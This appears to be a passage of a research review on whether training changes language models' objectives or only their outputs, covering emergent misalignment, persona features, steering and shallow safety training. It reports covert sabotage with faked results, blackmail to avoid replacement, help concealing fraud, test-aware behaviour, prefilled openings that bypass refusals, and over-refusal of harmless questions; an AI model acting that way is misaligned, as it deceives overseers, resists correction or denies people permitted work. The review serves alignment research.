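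A further experiment tested whether models would follow rules that fine-tuning had never demonstrated. This time all the fine-tuning examples openly favoured the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, never decided a case. Every copy learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On cases decided by the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 percent. So the models had learned something broader than the examples, but much narrower than a general aim of obeying the charter.

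Part of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. In a related test, the researchers removed the worked examples for all the rules and midtrained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on the remaining text. After ambiguous fine-tuning, it followed the charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent with worked examples and 22 percent with no charter documents. Removing the worked examples from the profit documents made hardly any difference, perhaps because "choose the lowest total" is easy to apply from a description.

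Baines and colleagues found even less transfer with an invented programming language called Python 4. They midtrained models on documents about the language's rules, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of those rules. During fine-tuning, the models became less likely to use four other rules described in the documents. Their programs still passed more tests, because the models solved the problems without those rules. Counting only successful programs would have suggested that the models had adopted all eight rules.

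### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases

When reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced the fine-tuning, the benefit of the charter documents fell from 34 to 8 percentage points, although the full results for this model, Gemma 4 26B, give 20 rather than 34 for what appears to be the same comparison. After the reinforcement learning, the copies with and without charter documents both preferred the cheapest crew. The reward depended only on naming the right crew, and adding up quotes is a simpler way to do that than applying the whole charter, so the models may have learned it through trial and error.

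When it wrote out its reasoning, the charter copy often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents. It still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

None of these variants tested whether a clerk would try other means to the same end, because it could only name a crew. Researchers could test this by hiding a crew's record to see whether the clerk asks for it, or by letting the clerk negotiate when the required crew is too expensive. Without such a test, Dispatch gives good evidence that documents can shape a preference between two rules, but much weaker evidence that they can create an objective.

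### From crews to harmful choices

Choosing a cheap crew in an imaginary port does not hurt anyone. The invented setting makes the results easier to interpret, because the pretraining data contained no opinions about the charter, but it also limits what can be concluded about harm. Pretraining data includes a great deal about cruelty and fraud, so opposing examples might have a larger or smaller effect on preferences about those subjects.

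Baines and colleagues tested something closer to harm by reproducing another group's experiment on model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents explaining how its developers want it to behave and why. They then fine-tuned the model on good behaviour, with varying shares of examples showing the opposite, and tested it in workplace simulations that tempted it into misconduct such as blackmail. With no opposing examples, Qwen2.5-32B's misconduct score was 0.06 with the documents and 0.44 without them. With 2 percent opposing examples, the scores were 0.31 and 0.65. With 20 percent, the model trained on the documents scored 0.67, the same as before any of this training.

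The remaining examples in this experiment unambiguously showed good conduct, so here a small minority did offset part of the effect of a large majority. The documents still reduced misconduct at every share of opposing examples the researchers tried. Another model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its original score only when 80 percent of the examples were opposing.

They also checked whether such documents change what a model learns from later examples or simply add a preference of their own. The documents explained a liking for cream cheese either by its low price or by American values, and the fine-tuning examples expressed the liking without the reason. The researchers then measured how strongly each model favoured affordability or America in general. For either trait T, the quantity of interest was

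interaction = T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive value means that the documents and examples together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the documents about American values made the model more pro-American on their own than when combined with the cream cheese examples. A developer who saw only the finished model could easily mistake this direct effect of the documents for a motive the model had inferred from its examples.

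### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model whether its training had changed it would be much easier than testing its choices. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tried this on GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. They fine-tuned the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effects with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured the harmfulness of the models' replies, asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. One indirect rating method assigned a language to each trait and asked the model to answer an unrelated question in the language of the trait that matched its own character.

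All scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful, and the table averages them over the three model sizes.

| Stage | Harmful replies | Harmful preferences | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

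Across 15 models, self-ratings of harmfulness correlated with harmful replies at 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking it. This is reasonable for detecting a large change, but the models were worst at reporting the harm that remained after correction. After training on correct trivia, they rated themselves nearly harmless and almost always stated good preferences, but their harmfulness score was still 0.43. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, as the score for full-size GPT-4.1 had fallen to 0.18.

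The scoring could explain part of that gap. The researchers kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that usually behaved well could score badly for harm and still rate itself accurately on average. Fifteen models are also a small sample, and the contrast between original and misaligned models probably produces much of the correlation.

A self-rating is also an output. A model that has started to write like a villain in reply to all kinds of questions will probably call itself evil too, whether or not it has any insight into its own conduct. This could explain why self-reports worked fairly well here and failed in Dispatch. Training on wrong trivia changed the character the model presented everywhere, while training on the 164 profit examples changed how it assigned crews but not how it conversed.

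### Measuring the same model again

Repeated behavioural tests don't rely on a model's description of itself, but small changes in their results can be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure how large a change must be for such tests to detect it. The questions covered whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. Kaplan used 30 questions for each of the first two subjects, with six phrasings of every question.

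To estimate the noise, Kaplan questioned every model twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. The smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time was

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

For questions about taking resources, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the models that answered directly. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the AI system that classified them, so asking more questions would help more than improving that system. This is a problem for tests with few questions. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and many replies to the same eight questions are not independent.

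Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table gives the change in the percentage of aligned answers about taking resources, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
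| Without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75 percent, the same model seemed unchanged when it reasoned but was 30 points worse when it did not. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to reduce the drift somewhat, although that result is less certain.

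Hidden bad intentions do not explain the difference, since the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then gave an aligned answer in less than 2 percent of replies. Kaplan suggests, among other explanations, that the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason first, because none of the training examples contained reasoning.

The result is evidence against a new objective, at least up to a share of 75 percent. A model with the objective of gaining resources should pursue it better when it can reason first. A tendency that nearly vanishes with a few sentences of reasoning looks more like a habit of answering in a certain way. That habit is still dangerous, since many operators switch reasoning off to save money. The study used two small models, and the reasoning version gave aligned answers about 95 percent of the time, so close to the maximum that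 differences would be hard to detect.

### Why agentic tests are hard to read

Unlike the questions above about what a model would do, agentic tests let it act, but many also give it the objective. In one well-known simulation, the prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, and some models blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. This shows what a model will do for an assigned goal, but not that training gave it that goal, which would presumably disappear with the prompt.

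Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied such conflicts systematically in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had the model compare goals in pairs by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms in pairs by how severe they were. From the answers they built a scale for each. They then asked the model to choose between committing a harm and losing a goal, and predicted its choices with

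log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ α + β(G) · importance of goal + β(H) · severity of harm

The two scales explained more than half of the variation in conflicts the researchers did not use to fit the formula. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe, so it weighed assigned goals against harms in a fairly regular way. To learn about trained objectives from this set-up, researchers would have to give the same prompt to two copies of a model trained differently and compare the results.

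A low rate of harmful actions can also be misleading. Jaipersaud and Creager split it into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A model that chooses harm in 10 percent of runs may reach a decision every time and choose harm in one run out of ten, or it may get lost in its inbox before reaching a decision in nine runs out of ten and choose harm in the other. In the simulated office, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and the rate fell as the model had to discover more for itself. A more capable successor with the same preferences could therefore look more dangerous because it would reach a decision more often.

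Mistakes can also resemble motives. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 working on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 from its funds. The model sends investors a figure that the company's lawyer has not approved, leaves the payment out of a reply to a suspicious investor, and relabels the payment in the accounts when the founder calls its label outdated. It refuses only when he wants to falsify the board's minutes.

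The model had opened files that revealed the problem, but it never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. It may have understood and gone along, or it may have failed to connect the documents. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and then warned the investors against the founder's wishes. No single objective easily explains all three runs, and differences in what the model noticed and when may explain them better.

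Another scenario in the same study produced behaviour that looks more purposeful. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research assistant whose project leader had overruled its objection to an experiment on another model. In one run, it concluded that openly cancelling the job would only lead the team to restart it. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported a normal run. In other runs it used different methods, including fake results. Lynch and colleagues counted covert sabotage in 11 of Gemini's 20 runs, and found only one case among the other eleven models they tested.

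This change of means is some evidence of an objective, but the scenario supplied much of that objective. The model read in the files that it had already raised objections and had them dismissed, so it could have been acting out a character whose views it had just read. The researchers also searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini. With 20 runs, the true rate of covert sabotage for this scenario could be from about 34 to 74 percent.

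Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is no clear sign that suspicion changed its behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and these numbers are too small to detect a moderate effect. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because the story seems to call for it, and its choices would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in real work.

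Kaplan checked for the same problem and found no more or less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. However, all the questions were fairly obvious tests, rated 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they seemed, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. One condition put 100 exchanges with harmful medical advice in the prompt instead of training on them. The model mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75 percent of the questions, far more than in any other condition, and its answers showed no drift. The examples may have had no influence, but a model that behaves better when it detects a test would have given the same result.

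## Measurements inside the network

Behavioural tests are much less useful if a model recognises them as tests, so researchers can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. If training has changed a trait or a belief, the change may show up in these numbers even when it doesn't show in the model's answers.

### Finding a direction

Suppose researchers want to know how a model represents malice. They collect malicious answers and harmless answers to the same questions, record the activations at one layer, average them within each group, and subtract one average from the other:

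v = mean(h for malicious answers) − mean(h for harmless answers)

Here h is the list of activations for one answer, usually several thousand numbers, and v is a direction in the space of possible activations.

In a simplified example, a layer has only two activations. Two malicious answers have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two harmless answers have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the malicious one gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

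To measure the trait in a new answer, researchers multiply each of the answer's activations by the matching number in u and add the results. The malicious average scores 7.8 and the harmless average scores 2.8. A new answer with activations (4, 2) scores 4.0, which is closer to the harmless average.

A high score only shows a correlation. If the malicious answers happened to be longer than the harmless ones, the direction might track length instead of malice. To test for cause, researchers change the activations while the model is writing:

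adding the direction: h + α · u

removing the direction: h − (h · u) · u

The constant α sets the strength of the push. With α = 3, the activations (4, 2) become (5.8, 4.4) and the score rises from 4 to 7. Removing the direction from (4, 2) gives (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. If adding u makes harmless answers malicious and removing it makes malicious answers harmless, then the direction affects malice and isn't just correlated with it. A strong push can also make a model incoherent, so researchers have to check that its answers still make sense.

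### Harmfulness directions during training

An exploratory study of the open model Olmo 3 7B shows why reading a direction isn't enough. The researchers used 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved between the start of pretraining and the end of post-training. At each checkpoint, they contrasted harmful requests with ordinary ones to find directions for seven categories of harmful request, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They then measured how often a new harmful request scored higher than an ordinary one along each direction.

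The directions succeeded at least about 90 percent of the time even at the earliest checkpoints, when the network was still close to random. It could not have learned the concept of harm by then, so the directions were probably detecting particular words. When the researchers rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, the success rate at early checkpoints dropped to between 60 and 80 percent, then rose with further training.

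The researchers next added directions from six of the checkpoints to the finished model's activations. The earliest directions broke the model or had no reliable effect. Those from roughly step 100,000 of pretraining onwards began to change its behaviour predictably, and those from post-training worked much better.

Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction made it refuse more requests, in some cases nearly all of them. Pushing it the opposite way only modestly reduced refusals from their usual rate of about 32 percent. The direction seems to represent recognition that a request is harmful, rather than willingness to do harm. This suggests that a model forms a usable concept of harm during pretraining and that post-training ties the concept more closely to refusal. The evidence comes from one model, and refusal is only an indirect measure of what the direction represents.

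### Persona vectors

Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the same subtraction to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method produces a vector automatically from an ordinary description of the trait. Researchers can then use the vector to steer the model or monitor the trait.

Persona vectors can also measure what fine-tuning has done to a model. Researchers give the same prompts to the model before and after training and compare the scores:

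shift = mean(h after · u) − mean(h before · u)

A positive shift means that the model has moved towards the trait. Chen and co-authors used such shifts to track changes in a model's character, and predicted those changes from the training data before fine-tuning. To do this, they compared the scores of the training answers with the scores of the answers the model would have given anyway. If the training answers score much higher for malice, fine-tuning will probably make the model more malicious. The two kinds of false-fact data from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues showed that this prediction has limits.

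Chen and co-authors also steered models during training by adding the vector for an unwanted trait, then stopped adding it after training. Because the vector already produces the trait, the weights don't have to change as much in that direction to fit the examples. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the prompt.

A follow-up tested this on a task that seems harmless, teaching a model new facts. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and rephrase each one as 20 short conversations. Fine-tuning on these conversations taught the model the facts but also made it more likely to invent answers to other questions. Steering against invention brought that tendency back to its original level, at different costs in what the model learned:

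| Training | Correct answers about the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| Fine-tuning, with steering afterwards | 37 |
| Fine-tuning, with steering during training | 79 |

The researchers had predicted the side effect because, before training, the model can't distinguish a new true fact from an invented one, so learning to state new facts may also teach it to state invented ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary, correct medical answers did not increase invention, flattery or malice, which suggests fine-tuning on question-and-answer data doesn't automatically change these traits.

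This experiment shows that training on facts can change a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. The disposition probably changed because the assistant stated the facts in conversations, which gave the model examples of confident answers about unfamiliar events. Training on an article with the same facts might not have had this effect. The facts were not chosen for their connection with harm, and a tendency to invent answers is not an objective.

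### The toxic persona feature

Researchers who start from a named trait can find only what they thought to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched for the relevant traits instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for some of that model's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features.

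The researchers then compared the original GPT-4o with copies fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

They called the most effective feature the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on prompts that ask a model to play a character in order to get around its safeguards. Adding the feature made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

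Wang and colleagues propose an explanation close to that of Marks and colleagues, that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens bad characters the model learned in pretraining, along with those characters' other habits. The feature adds a measurable mechanism to this explanation.

A reinforcement learning experiment also gives the explanation some support. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written example, so the broad trait was probably already easy for the model to learn. In their private reasoning, some of the models trained this way referred to themselves as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

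The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all of the misbehaviour. Steering a model with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Models trained on insecure code mentioned control and violations of privacy more often, and those trained on bad advice gave users harmful advice more often. "Misalignment" here means a mixture of traits that varies with the training data.

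The feature can reveal a change before ordinary tests do. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the usual chat questions but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest among those the researchers examined. However, they had picked it partly because it was active in many of those models, so new models would give a fairer test.

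*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four open models. Steering with these features raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62 percent. To look for the features' origin, the paper then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text associated with them, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who harm others.

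Finding text that matches a feature doesn't prove that the text created it. To test this, researchers would have to pretrain a model without those stories and see whether fine-tuning still made it misaligned. But the result could help explain why filtering out text about AI did not protect the Geodesic models from emergent misalignment. If models learn the relevant character mostly from stories about human villains, removing stories about AI would leave it largely intact.

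### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same character, models trained on them should change in similar ways. Soligo and co-authors tested this in 2025 by comparing directions for misalignment from models trained on different sets of bad advice. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Li and colleagues measured entanglement the same way but ignored the sign.

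According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the similarities were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data cut misalignment by 90 percent in one case and 78 percent in another.

All these models started from the same released model, so they may be more alike than models from different developers would be. The effect of removing the direction also depends on how researchers remove it. Removing it from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, but not from the activations, reduced misalignment only from 17 to 13 percent. Much of the change therefore probably begins elsewhere in the network and affects this direction indirectly.

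The similarity also seems to depend on the kind of training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports high similarity among models trained on advice and general chat, but low and sometimes negative similarity between those models and ones trained on code. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction made it less misaligned, while removing the direction from an insecure-code model made it more misaligned. Both sets of results are consistent with a shared direction for bad advice, but not with a single direction for all misalignment.

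Models may share other components even where their directions differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies three attention heads involved in misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. Activations at these heads in one model could partly replace those in another.

Some researchers doubt that the change has a stable internal form. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly, and existing methods found only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature.

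Researchers also disagree about what fine-tuning changes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that it weakens shared directions that had kept the model safe, rather than adding a new trait. Vetter and colleagues found signs of both. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

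Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could in principle teach a model to give bad advice only about medicine. In a second paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and co-authors argue that training more easily finds the broad solution, which is to give bad advice on any topic. One reason could be that the network already has a direction that makes all kinds of bad advice more probable, and strengthening it immediately improves the fit to the medical examples. For the narrow solution, the model must also check the topic, and the examples don't reward that check, as with insecure code.

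Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the model learned during fine-tuning. They found no strong cases in which a model fitted the training data equally well but behaved better on other questions. This could mean narrow solutions are rare, or just that these training schedules didn't reach them.

A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could also predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. The pattern of misbehaviour therefore depends partly on how the model already represented those questions, not only on the new examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that why the misalignment spreads so broadly is still disputed.

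### Removing the weights that write harmful content

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They wanted to find out whether the ability to write harmful content is separate from the ability to recognise it. For each weight W, they calculated

importance = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes with W. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.2 has an importance of −0.1. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely.

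The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The table shows results for two models. For every measure except trivia, the researchers wrote the first few words of each answer to get around refusals.

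| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama, after | Qwen2.5 14B, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised (%) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless requests called harmful (%) | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions correct (%) | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |

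The separation is real but incomplete. The altered models could still recognise and explain harm, though somewhat less well. They raised more false alarms, and without the added opening words they refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful. Llama also refused 70 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 percent before it was altered.

The change in the models went beyond greater reluctance. Also removing the weights responsible for refusal often made them answer harmful requests with gibberish. A model that had lost only its refusal weights wrote harmful content fluently but became worse at explaining the harm. After one aggressive version of this removal, Qwen objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

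The models had also kept most of their underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to write harmful content, although some answers still lacked substance. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail, while the altered copy gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description.

Weights found using one type of harm also affected others. For instance, removing the weights found using malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The mechanism is therefore broader than a set of memorised answers.

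A separate mechanism for writing harmful content also seems to depend on post-training, and pretraining on harmful text apparently doesn't produce one by itself. In a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints, Orgad and colleagues tested how far they could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia scores by more than 10 percentage points. With refusal disabled, the reduction was 38.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1 percent after preference optimisation. They caution that identifying the cause would require a controlled experiment.

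Using the same method, the researchers found weights that contributed to emergent misalignment, removed them from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on bad advice. The model still learned to give bad advice on the trained subject but showed less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights found with one subject also limited the spread of misalignment from training on another. Training can therefore find a narrow solution when part of the broad one is unavailable. Removing the weights used to write harmful content on request had a much weaker effect, so that ability and emergent misalignment appear to rely on largely different weights.

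### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Training on documents may leave character unchanged but alter what a model believes. The experiments on documents about AI misbehaviour mostly did not check whether the models believed what they had read. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three criteria for a deep belief:

- The model uses the fact in related tasks, including ones that don't mention it.
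- The model keeps the belief when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it.
- The model's activations represent the fact in the same way as facts it learned in pretraining.

One of the 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. If a model believes this claim, it should use 450°F when writing code for a smart oven, and take the higher temperature into account when estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens. A model that only repeats the claim might still use the correct 350°F in the code.

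For each fact, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this training with a prompt that argued for the fact and with a method that directly edits the model's weights to change individual statements. Direct editing performed poorly throughout. Prompting worked in related tasks but often failed when another model argued against the fact.

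Training on documents usually produced a belief that met the first two criteria. The models mostly kept the false belief even when a prompt told them they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Across six facts, longer reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B. Sometimes the model considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F, the false one.

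Training on documents worked well for believable claims about recent events but much less reliably for obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim didn't have one consistent belief about it. It used the claim to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The internal evidence was also mixed. A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them in a smaller Llama model. All the claims it missed were among the most plausible. Of these, it missed every one about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The claims it caught were not necessarily ones the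 model disbelieved, because the probe may have been detecting the style of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

Documents can therefore change a model's beliefs, not only its statements, if the claims are plausible. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims, not beliefs about what is good. Their results don't establish how deeply Jose and Stastny's models believed that cheating was acceptable. They also don't show that believing an AI system would deceive people makes a model more inclined to deceive them itself.

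### From traits to objectives

The toxic persona feature is a direction that controls harmful speech across topics as different as antifreeze, politics and boredom, which is good evidence of a disposition rather than a memorised output. A memorised reply about antifreeze should appear mainly in response to prompts like those in training, and changing it should have little effect on answers about other topics. Removing a direction gives stronger evidence than adding one, because a strong artificial push can produce behaviour the model would never show by itself.

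Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it write like a comically evil character, but this does not show that its objectives changed. Such a character may talk about ruling the world without taking any steps towards it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the steered model would try another method when the first one failed, or give anything up to reach a result. The weight-removal experiments measure the ability to write certain text, and a model could lose that ability while still pursuing a harmful result by other means.

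A model's objective can also have little to do with malice. Anthropic's reward-seeking model behaved well in ordinary chat, and the ship-crew clerk of Baines and colleagues preferred the cheapest crew. Either might show almost no shift along a persona vector for malice. Finding no change along a few known directions is therefore weak evidence that a model's objectives have stayed the same.

Researchers could look for activation directions linked to a model's choices instead of its statements. In the ship-crew experiment, they could take the average activations when the model chooses the cheapest crew, subtract the average when it chooses the charter's crew, and remove the resulting direction. If the model then switched to the charter's crew, that would show that the direction influences the choice. To connect the direction with an objective, they would also need to test whether removing it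 stopped the model from asking about prices they had hidden.

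## What alignment training does to outputs and to objectives

Developers use alignment training to make a model helpful, honest and safe, whatever its pretraining text contained. Like training on harmful text, it may change the model's objectives or only its outputs. A model that refuses to help a poisoner may have a broad disposition to prevent harm, or it may only have learned to write refusals. Developers also need to know whether the effect lasts, because a model usually goes through several more rounds of training.

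### Refusals and the first words of a reply

In the simplest kind of safety training, a model learns from examples of refusals, or from pairs of replies in which the refusal is the better one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that in Llama-2 and Gemma, which are now old models, this training had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply.

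A model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is roughly

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safety training answers 90 percent of requests for a poison recipe with the opening "Sure, here is how", and gives a working recipe in 80 percent of those cases. It then produces both the opening and a working recipe for 72 percent of requests. If safety training cuts the chance of that opening to 1 percent and changes nothing else, that figure falls to 0.8 percent. But an attacker who can write the opening for the model still gets the recipe 80 percent of the time. Qi and co-authors therefore proposed limiting how much any later fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a response.

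Later work showed that safety training can affect tokens further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference optimisation with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe replies. The staged method produced about three times as much total suppression. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply a prewritten opening for the reply.

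A model may still detect that its text is harmful after an attacker has bypassed its refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted replies with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and read the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the replies grew longer. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply separated them much less clearly. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that detecting harm and writing harmful content depend on partly separate mechanisms.

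All of this concerns outputs and, at best, a disposition to refuse. If a model had the objective of preventing a poisoning and couldn't refuse, it would look for another way, such as warning someone. Token probabilities can't show whether a model would do that.

### Good examples and good reasons

Anthropic has tested several alternatives to training on plain examples of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing people in simulations. They used three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22 percent of runs on average.

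The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to act openly and leave important decisions to people. The assistant resisted in these too, but it usually also discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts, with the extra instructions removed, cut the rate to about 3 percent.

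In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. In one example, a user in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity wonders whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that operators can easily reverse.

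| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Resisting temptation | 30 | 15 |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | 30 | 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | 1 |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 | 1 |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, while training on the test-like text did not improve that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the simulation, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to the test had suppressed the blackmail more than it had changed the model's wider disposition.

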